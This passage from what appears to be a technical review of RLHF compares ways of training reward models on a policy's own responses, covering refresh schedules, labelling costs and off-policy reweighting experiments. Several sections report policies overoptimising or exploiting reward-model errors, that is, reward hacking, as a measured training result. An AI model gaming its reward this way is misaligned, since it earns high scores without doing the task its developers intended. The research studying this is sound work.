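Pace and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the match mattered. The summaries in the human pairs were orders of magnitude less likely under the policy than the West-of-N responses. Because West-of-N picks extreme responses, its pairs became less likely under the policy as N grew, but even at N = 64 they were much more likely than the human pairs.

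When the team dropped the new pairs that the policy was least likely to write, the reward model chose better responses in best-of-N. They also repeated the procedure, sampling new responses from the latest trained policy and labelling them with the previous reward model. Each repetition improved best-of-N results but shrank the accuracy gain on human pairs. This would be expected if the reward model was specialising in the policy's current responses, since other models wrote the responses in the human pairs.

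The headline gain of 2.3 points is weak evidence about the effect of matching, because it measures accuracy on other models' responses, where a matched reward model should have no special advantage. The best-of-N results are more relevant because they test choices among the policy's own responses.

The West-of-N pairs covered the same prompts as the held-back human pairs they replaced, but the two sets differed in who labelled the responses and how far apart the responses in each pair were in quality, as well as in who wrote them. The difference in quality gaps is large. If the quality of a policy's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 differ on average by about 4.2 times as much as two random responses do. If two random responses differ by 0.4 points, a person would prefer the better one about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for the best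 and worst of 64. The real gap is smaller because the base model ranks responses imperfectly.

Wider gaps also make the base model's labels more reliable. Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's probabilities are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, a best-worst pair has the correct label with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ as N grows, or at least 80% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The proof assumes that the policy sometimes writes two responses that labellers would always rank the same way, which may not hold for every prompt.

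Label quality alone can have a large effect on the policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares two reward models trained on the same kind of data, but with 30% of the labels randomly flipped for one of them. The policy trained against the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the policy trained against the noisy one. If an experiment changes both the source of the responses and the accuracy of the labels, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

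The base model may also have helped by being more accurate. It compares two responses directly, which is easier than scoring each one, and its accuracy on the summaries was 72.5%, against 70.9% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same human pairs. The West-of-N reward model also reached 72.5%, so its gain in accuracy could have come from learning from the base model's more accurate labels. Pace and colleagues did find larger gains when the labels came from a model that compares responses directly than when they came from a reward model.

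In the second row of the table, where N = 2, the pairs matched the policy just as closely, but the reward model became slightly less accurate. The base model had to label every pair, including many that were hard to judge, and its mistakes went into the training data. So matched responses with poor labels did not help, and the later gains depended on selecting pairs that were easy to label.

The other two pieces of evidence also have alternative explanations. The filter used the total log probability of both responses, which falls as a response gets longer, so it may have favoured short summaries. The repeated rounds used a new labelling model each time and responses from a better policy.

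The West-of-N experiments did not include a run with the best and worst of 64 responses from a different model, selected and labelled in the same way, which would have helped isolate the effect of the source. The nearest baseline was RLCD, in which another model writes one summary under an instruction to be, for example, coherent and one under an instruction to be incoherent. West-of-N did better, but RLCD takes its labels from the instructions, so the two methods differ in labelling as well as in the source of the responses.

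### Why the policy matters to the reward model

Even with its training responses held fixed, a reward model can suit one policy better than another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by looking at how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses. Policy training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy tends to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

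They measure the spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt,

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. Unlike accuracy, $V$ depends on how far apart the scores are. Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts and measured at the start. Halving $V$ raises this minimum time by 26%, and cutting it to a thousandth raises it tenfold. The same limit applies to the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, and it only limits how fast training can go. A large $V$ does not guarantee fast progress.

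A second theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. Suppose responses A and B are both excellent. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while the other does the same for B. If a policy writes A 30% of the time and B once in a million times, the first reward model has a $V$ of 0.84 and the second about 0.000004. The first can train this policy quickly, while the second can barely train it. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ranking reverses. The proof assumes each response has its own adjustable probability, which is simpler than a real language model.

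Scores must be on the same scale before their variances can be compared, because doubling every score quadruples $V$ without adding information. Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. $V$ is then the share of the total variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which give the policy no information about which response to prefer.

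They then trained six policies against each of four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The policies came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and from Llama 3.2. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold model. The table shows the average rise in gold score over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.017.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
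|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, supervised | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model differs by policy, but the differences are modest. GRM-Llama came first for four of the six policies, though its lead in the last row is smaller than the variation between runs. With a different training algorithm, RM-Tulu no longer led on the supervised Llama-3.2-1B.

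Variance explains only part of the pattern. RM-Gemma had the highest $V$ for every policy, and its own scores rose the most or nearly the most, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and usually gave the smallest gold gain. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models were equally accurate on the policy's responses (70.0%). GRM-Gemma trained the better policy even though GRM-Llama had the higher $V$ (0.53 against 0.41), so something other than accuracy and variance must have mattered.

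The base network, which developers turn into a reward model, may be one such factor. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning can go much worse when the reward model and the policy do not descend from the same model. They recommend against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score. However, a developer can match the base network and still train the reward model entirely on other models' responses.

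All 24 combinations in the table raised the gold score, so a reward model can improve a policy it wasn't tailored to. The results show that a reward model should fit its policy, but not whether training on matched responses is the way to achieve that.

### Experiments that vary the source

Razin and colleagues answer that question more directly in another experiment from the same paper. They trained five reward models for a Pythia-2.8B policy on the same 33,135 prompts. The policy generated the response pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM labelled every pair, and every reward model began as a copy of the starting model. This is close to the clean test of accuracy that Lin and colleagues' results on mixed datasets could not provide.

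| Share of policy-matched pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's pairs | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| $V$ for the policy | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Replacing all the foreign pairs with matched ones raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7.3 points. In three variations, with a smaller policy, a different starting model or a different gold model, the gain was 10 to 13.5 points. The same change lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 to 20 points. Keeping a quarter of the pairs foreign avoided most of that loss, recovering 7 to 16 points, and lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by at most 1.5 points.

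In one variation, the team fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred responses in the UltraFeedback training set, which should have made its writing more like the response pairs from other models. Matching still produced its largest accuracy gain in this variation, 13.5 points. This may be because telling apart two responses from the same model is a different skill from comparing responses from two models, even if their styles are similar.

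Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Matched pairs also widened the spread of the scores, which should speed up training according to their theorem. The evidence that spread drives the result is less consistent. The correlation between $V$ and the first epoch's gold gain was 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in the variations, and each figure comes from a handful of reward models. One of those was an artificial model with perfect accuracy, which the team made by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

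Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ran a similar comparison on medical questions with a larger policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each of 5,000 prompts, they sampled two responses from the policy or two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and GPT-4.1 labelled all the pairs. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the policy against each one. To evaluate the trained policies, they had GPT-4.1 compare their answers with Qwen3-8B's, and also used HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written scoring criteria.

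| Training pairs for the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The policy trained with the matched reward model did better on both measures. Its 4.4-point lead in win rate is a little over two standard errors with 1,000 test prompts, but that doesn't account for differences between training runs, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. The reward model trained on both sources gave the highest win rate, but it had twice as many pairs, so the gain may come from the extra data.

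The mixture did not improve HealthBench scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemini's responses trained the reward model to favor superficial features that an AI judge scores highly. Since GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the policies, its biases could have raised the win rate without the policy improving. Zhang and colleagues also note that other teams have trained good reward models on other models' responses with far more data, up to 20 million examples. The result therefore fits the argument that pairs matched to the policy matter most when labels are scarce.

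The same paper explains why a developer might still want a stronger model's responses. Suppose that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the KL penalty strength is 0.1. Under the formula for the ideal policy, about 63% of the trained policy's responses would come from what the reward model ranked as the starting model's top tenth, and fewer than 1% would come from the bottom half. The reward model's mistakes about the best responses therefore cause most of the harm, but a few samples from the policy rarely include such responses. West-of-N finds them by sampling 64 times, but it then compares them with the worst responses, which teaches the reward model little about the differences within the top tenth.

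Zhang and colleagues had more success when they used the stronger responses to write checklists. GPT-4.1 compared strong responses and wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked the policy's answers against it. With checklists based on responses from 16 leading models, the policy's win rate reached 34.4% and its HealthBench score 0.351. Checklist scores can be independent of whose style an answer resembles, while a trained reward model's scores may not be. This suggests that part of the harm from other models' responses comes from how a reward model learns from them.

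These two experiments agree with the earlier result from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. But all three used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and these two took their labels from AI models. In both, the matched pairs were probably closer in quality than at least some of the foreign ones, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the responses' source from the effect of the quality gap. This makes it harder to tell why matching helps, but it matters less to a developer who only wants to know which data to collect, because the gaps come with the source.

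### What a clean comparison would look like

A cleaner experiment would use two policies from different families, A and B, and train one reward model on each policy's responses. Everything else would stay fixed, as in the accuracy test proposed earlier. Both reward models would use a base network unrelated to either policy, to avoid the lineage problem that Malik and colleagues describe. Each policy would then train separately against each reward model. The win rates in the table are invented.

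| | Reward model trained on A's responses | Reward model trained on B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 54% |
| Policy B | 57% | 55% |

A developer who tested only policy A would see a 6-point gain and credit all of it to matching. The second row shows that A's responses are better training data for both policies, by 4 points on average. The policies average 57.5% with their own reward models and 55.5% with each other's, so matching itself adds 2 points. With 2,500 test prompts per policy, a 2-point effect would be about two standard errors, so the experiment would need several training runs and probably more prompts.

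The experiment should also control the quality gap, as He and colleagues did for DPO. Running the comparison once with natural gaps and once with equal gaps would show how much of the benefit comes from the gap. Collecting several labels per pair, from people or from a judge not used in the final evaluation, would show whether labels for one source are noisier. A mixed set of the same total size would test whether a modest share of pairs from other models lowers policy quality as little as it lowered accuracy in Razin and colleagues' experiment. *PILAF* (2025) suggests another option, deriving a sampling rule for the pairs from the goal of improving the policy instead of assuming that plain samples from the policy are best.

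*EnGRICH* (2026) provides a usable protocol for the reinforcement learning stage. It trains the same policy against each of four reward models, with the same prompts, settings and number of sampled responses, and uses evaluators that are independent of the reward models. The reward models stay frozen throughout, which a comparison of response sources would also need, because updating them during training would blur the difference between the sources. The four reward models differ in training method, so they do not test the effect of where the training responses came from.

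Which reward model produces the better policy can also depend on how long the policy trains. Raychev and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on their story task with the same model before that training. Both wrote out their reasoning. The policy trained with the task-trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the untrained judge stood at 542. Comparing only the peaks would lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing only step 460. Reporting the whole curve, and the KL divergence at each point, would show whether a matched reward model improves the policy faster, raises its peak or delays overoptimisation. Whether it delays overoptimisation matters most for the drift argument.

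## What it costs to collect new pairs for each new policy

A policy's responses change as it trains, so a developer who wants to keep the reward model's training data matched to the policy has to sample new pairs from the latest version, label them and retrain the reward model. With human labels, a few rounds of this can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take most of a year. With AI labels, the data for one round can cost a few hundred dollars, and retraining the policy becomes the larger expense.

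### Weekly refreshes at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic refreshed its reward model about once a week. The company's earlier reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices well on familiar pairs, but accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Good answers were rare in the training data and are also harder to tell apart.

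In another test, the team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Both reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policies higher than the other did, a sign that the policies were exploiting that model's errors.

The team concluded that the reward model needed more high-scoring responses, and that the trained policy was the best source of them. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Over about five weeks they collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, in addition to 96,000 from earlier models.

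The new pairs were harder to judge. The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the starting model, 70% on pairs from best-of-N sampling, and 67% on pairs from the trained policies. It had been trained on all three kinds, so accuracy probably fell more because the responses in each pair were closer in quality than because the pairs were unfamiliar.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this process to those trained on the older data. But the newer policies also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a fairer test. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the starting model, best-of-N sampling and the refreshed policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model and compared the two policies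 by Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The policy trained against the mixture's reward model was clearly ahead.

So, with the same number of labels, the reward model learned more from pairs generated by better policies. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refreshes, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better. Even after the refreshes, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward model's predictions. The team attributed a significant part of this mismatch to distribution shift.

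Collecting new pairs from each new policy can also narrow the data, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different weeks and points in training. The data then matches the current policy less closely, but a good kind of answer is less likely to disappear from it.

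### What other developers have done

Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. It gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and before each round of tuning it collected new pairs from the latest version of the model. It kept public pairs of other models' responses in the training data and saw no harm from them. *PILAF* describes collecting extra pairs partway through training as standard practice.

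Open recipes have more often collected their pairs only once. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used pairs for which a pool of models answered each prompt and a judge scored the answers. The more recent Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used a cheaper method that needs no judge, described below. Neither method updates the pairs as the policy changes.

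### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refreshes on models small enough that they could repeat the whole process many times. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. They then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model (160 million in some runs) and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They used a very weak KL penalty, so the policy could move hundreds of nats from its starting model.

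They compared several ways of passing information from one round to the next, in nearly all cases with eight random seeds.

| Choice at each refresh | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs for the reward model | Latest round, equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward model for training the policy | Newest, or one of several combinations of all so far | No combination clearly beat the newest at 70 million parameters, though some improved a lot at 160 million |
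| Where policy training begins | Starting model, last trained policy, or a blend | Returning to the starting model was the most robust |

In the first round, before any refresh, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and fell below zero. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive whichever way the team combined the pairs. Keeping every round's pairs helped most between 50 and 200 nats.

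The reward model trained only on the latest round is the clearer evidence for matching the training pairs to the current policy. It had 1,000 pairs, the same number as the first-round model, yet the policy trained against it did not collapse. The advantage of training on all rounds is harder to interpret, because that reward model had 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. When the team sampled from all rounds but kept the total at 1,000, the result was only slightly better than with the latest round alone. No set-up used all 4,000 labels on the starting model's responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether four small rounds beat one large one.

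Each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, but by less than the round before. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Policies that had already overoptimised were hard to correct. When training continued from the last policy with an equal-sized sample of pairs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the last policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

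Wolf and colleagues also explain why more rounds of retraining may not converge to a good reward model. They call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced gives back the same reward model. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally doesn't meet that condition.

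If each refresh uses only the latest responses, the linear reward model from the earlier worked example can switch every time between rewarding larger $x$ and rewarding smaller $x$, sending the policy back and forth. The quadratic model avoids this.

### The price of a refresh

Suppose a developer refreshes $K$ times, with $n$ pairs each time. Let $g$ be the price of generating one response, $\ell$ the price of one label, and $T$ the cost of retraining the reward model and the policy. The total is

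$$C = K\,\big[\,n(2g + \ell) + T\,\big],$$

plus the cost of waiting for the labels.

Published prices for human labels vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00, and puts an AI label at $0.001 to $0.01. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) derives a price of $1.30 to $1.55 from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The same paper calculates that an AI-labelled pair costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries when an 8-billion-parameter model writes the responses and a 32-billion-parameter model labels them.

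| Price per pair | One refresh of 20,000 pairs | Five refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Human label, $0.10–0.70 | $2,000–14,000 | $10,000–70,000 |
| Human label, $0.50–1.00 | $10,000–20,000 | $50,000–100,000 |
| Human label, $1.30–1.55 | $26,000–31,000 | $130,000–155,000 |
| Two responses and an AI label, $0.0102–0.0194 | $204–388 | $1,020–1,940 |

The human rows don't include the cost of generating the responses, which is at most a cent or two per pair if an 8-billion-parameter model writes them. Human labels therefore cost 5 to 150 times as much as AI labels, depending on the estimates used.

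A stronger AI judge costs more. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling Tülu 3's preference data with GPT-4o at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or nearly 4 cents a prompt. That price covers scoring several responses to each prompt, not a single comparison. Labelling a new set of the same size for each of five policies would cost about $50,000, plus the cost of generating the responses.

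Retraining the reward model adds little to the cost. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.0002 per example. The paper gives a figure of $0.00001, which appears to be an error. If the developer keeps every round's pairs, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, and retrains on all of them each round, five rounds of 20,000 new pairs mean training on 300,000 pairs in total instead of 100,000. Training on 300,000 pairs would cost about $50, or $100 if a pair counts as two examples.

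Retraining the policy costs far more than labelling new pairs with an AI. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning, which comes to about $13,400 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. Modern GPUs would finish sooner, so this overstates today's cost. At that price, a developer who restarts from the starting model at every refresh would pay about $67,000 for five full runs. That is more than 30 times the cost of the AI-labelled pairs and about the same as human labels at 70 cents each.

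Human labels also take time. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 20,000 pairs take 7 to 10 weeks, and five refreshes of that size take 33 to 50 weeks. If policy training continues in the meantime, the pairs are out of date by the time they are labeled. Smaller rounds shorten the wait. This team could label the 1,000 pairs per round used in Wolf and colleagues' experiment in less than four days, though a larger model might need more pairs.

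### Choosing pairs that are worth more

A developer can also spend less by sampling more informative pairs. *PILAF* does this by comparing the current policy with its starting model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If $h$ is the policy's logits and $h_0$ the starting model's, *PILAF* draws half of its pairs with one response from each of

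$$\pi^{+} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\beta)h - \beta h_0\big), \qquad \pi^{-} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\beta)h + \beta h_0\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The other half are ordinary pairs from the policy. Suppose training has raised a token's logit from 1 to 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^{+}$ uses 3.2 and $\pi^{-}$ uses 2.8. One response therefore exaggerates what training has changed and the other partly undoes it, so the label helps to show whether the change was an improvement.

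*PILAF* proves that, to a first approximation, training on a slightly more complicated version of these pairs moves the policy in the direction that most improves the true objective. Its experiment with Llama-3.1-8B used a reward model in place of human labellers and compared sampling methods in the second round of DPO. *PILAF*'s sampling method reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through training, with around 40% less training time. It finished with a higher average reward than ordinary sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and a smaller KL divergence (25 nats against 35).

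Sampling from $\pi^{+}$ or $\pi^{-}$ requires running both models, so an average pair costs $3g + \ell$ instead of $2g + \ell$. If 40% fewer pairs are enough, the same result costs $0.6(3g + \ell) = 1.8g + 0.6\ell$, which is lower even if labels are free. However, each round's pairs in the experiment were labelled before training began, so a developer saves on labels only if they know in advance to buy a smaller batch. The method also can't help in the first round, when the policy and the starting model are identical. It was tested only with DPO.

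Melikidze and colleagues have 30 open models from 12 families each write a response to every prompt. A set of small reward models estimates the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system picks two responses for an AI judge to compare. Their two best selection rules favor pairs that probably differ a lot in quality. Rules that favored the best responses did worse because they often paired two good ones.

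The main result is for DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 labels on selected pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set without selection, which is roughly a third fewer labels.

Selection requires fewer labels but more generated responses. For a reward model, 40,000 prompts with 30 responses each cost $1{,}200{,}000g + 40{,}000\ell$, compared with $120{,}000g + 60{,}000\ell$ for 60,000 ordinary pairs. Selection is cheaper only if a label costs more than 54 responses. At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, a response from an 8-billion-parameter model costs at most half a cent, so the break-even label price is at most about 28 cents. Most human labels cost more than that, and most AI labels cost much less. Larger models in the pool would raise the break-even price.

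### Pairs that need no labels

Geng and colleagues label pairs without a judge. They pair a response from a small model with one from an even smaller model in the same family and assume the larger model's response is better. For Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. Generating the preferred responses took about 6% as much computation as the original Tülu 3 recipe.

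Training Tülu 3's supervised model on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger overall than the policy. The original Tülu 3 pairs raised it to 63.0. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, the policy's score generally rose with the average quality gap between the two responses in a pair, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

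Melikidze and colleagues tested a similar recipe for both DPO and reward models, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the gain over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| How the pairs were chosen | Policy trained by DPO | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
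| Two models at random, with a label | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Small and large Qwen models, no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Best and worst of 30, all judged | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large expected gap, two judged | +0.120 to +0.127 | +0.312 to +0.339 |

The unlabelled pairs produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the narrow source of the responses. The larger model's response also wins every pair, so the reward model may learn the style shortcut described earlier for one-sided pairs. The reward model results matter more for this topic, and they suggest that a developer can't skip the labels.

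A version of the method can use the policy's own responses. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. But the policy's response is the preferred one in every pair, so a reward model trained on these pairs would not directly learn which of the policy's own responses are better.

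### When one broad reward model costs less

The human labelling for Skywork's public reward models took about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at 2,000 to 3,000 a week. That would be enough to collect 20,000 new pairs for each of four to six policies. At the same price per label, a developer who expects to train more policies than that would spend less on labelling by building one broad reward model.

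The quality of a preference dataset depends on more than its size. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to Skywork's initial set gave almost no improvement, while human-verified pairs, about 2% of the final pool, produced most of the gains. A team that downloads the finished reward model, as Amazon's Rufus-Air team did, doesn't have to collect or verify any of these pairs.

Pairs are also easier to reuse within one model family. Nearly all the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected came from models with 52 billion parameters, but policies more than fifty times smaller improved when trained against the resulting reward models. Some of the smaller policies were unstable, which the team thinks is because their responses were unlike the reward models' training data. A developer who releases several sizes of one model may therefore not need to collect separate pairs for each.

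AI labels weaken the financial case for a broad reward model. At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, the 5,000 matched pairs that Zhang and colleagues used for their medical policy would cost $50 to $100, far less than a policy training run. A broad model saves money mainly when the labels must come from people, especially paid experts, or when someone else has already paid for the model.

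## Adapting a reward model to a new policy without new labels

Each refresh needs new labels, so several teams have tried to adapt the reward model without them. Some reuse the old human labels and change how much each pair counts. Others use the reward model or the policy to label the policy's new responses.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues keep the labelled pairs that the starting model $\pi_0$ wrote. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, which is the likelihood ratio from the first section, with $\pi$ as the current policy:

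$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ cancels out of the weights because it does not depend on which model wrote the two responses. The weighted average loss over the old pairs equals the expected loss on the current policy's pairs. With enough pairs, training then finds the best fit to the policy's responses instead of the starting model's.

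The linear reward model $r = wx$ from the earlier example shows the effect of weighting the pairs (here $w$ is the slope, not the pair weight). Suppose 900 old pairs compare $x = 1$ with $x = 2$, where the larger $x$ usually wins, and 100 compare $x = 2$ with $x = 3$, where the smaller usually wins. The best slope is 0.78, so the model rewards a larger $x$. If the current policy writes the two kinds of pair in the opposite proportions, the first kind gets weight 1/9 and the second gets weight 9, and the best slope becomes −0.78. The slope now has the right sign for the policy, without any new labels. But the 1,000 weighted pairs are only about as informative as 123 equally weighted ones, because 100 pairs have 90% of the weight.

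The full procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a reward model on the starting model's pairs, with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weights for the old pairs and retrain the reward model with them.
4. Make the current policy the new reference point for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's optimiser and its value function, the network that predicts how much reward to expect.
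5. Continue training the policy, and return to step 3.

The table shows the share of prompts on which a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The corrected method ran for three stages. Each figure for Pythia 1B summaries is an average over three random seeds, and the other rows use one seed each. The table also includes Ackermann and colleagues' version of Reward Learning on Policy, a self-labelling method described below.

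| Task and policy | Starting model | Fixed reward model | Reward Learning on Policy | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | not run | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | not run | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
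| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The gains are 9 to 28 points on summaries but only about 3 on chat. The largest gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the Pythia 1B policy's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes, not much longer than the standard method's 549, because retraining the reward model is quick compared with generating text.

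### What does the work

The weights may account for little of this gain. In a separate single-seed experiment with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues added parts of the procedure to the standard method.

| Training | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Plus resets of the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| Plus a moving reference point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
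| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points, since it lets the policy move further from its starting point. In theory, if every stage converged against the same reward model, three stages at a $\beta$ of 0.05 would give the same policy as one stage at a $\beta$ of about 0.017. In practice, a weaker penalty improved standard PPO, but it still did worse than the full method. The baseline in the main results was not tuned. The team used a $\beta$ of 0.05 throughout and found only after the main experiments that 0.03 gave the baseline a better gold score. They did not tune $\beta$ for their own method either.

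The remaining 4.2 points came with the retrained reward models. But no run retrained the reward model without weights, and that comparison matters because the weights were nearly equal. Raw ratios for whole responses are enormous, so a few pairs would dominate the loss. The team therefore raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. In the main runs they also mixed some of the policy's own probability into the denominator, which by their formula caps the ratio at 10 before the power is applied. Since $10^{0.001}$ is 1.002, no pair could gain more than 0.2% in weight. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely kept about 90% of its weight. In the linear example, weights this close to equal would leave the slope at 0.78.

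Ackermann and colleagues tried raising the ratio to powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The policy won 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% of comparisons respectively, against 64.4% for PPO. A ratio of $e^{100}$ becomes a weight of about 1.1 at a power of 0.001 and about 20 at 0.03, yet the win rates were similar and showed no trend, which suggests that the exact size of the weights mattered little. Ackermann and colleagues justify 0.001 as roughly giving the geometric mean of the per-token ratios over responses of 106 tokens, but that mean would need a power of about 0.01.

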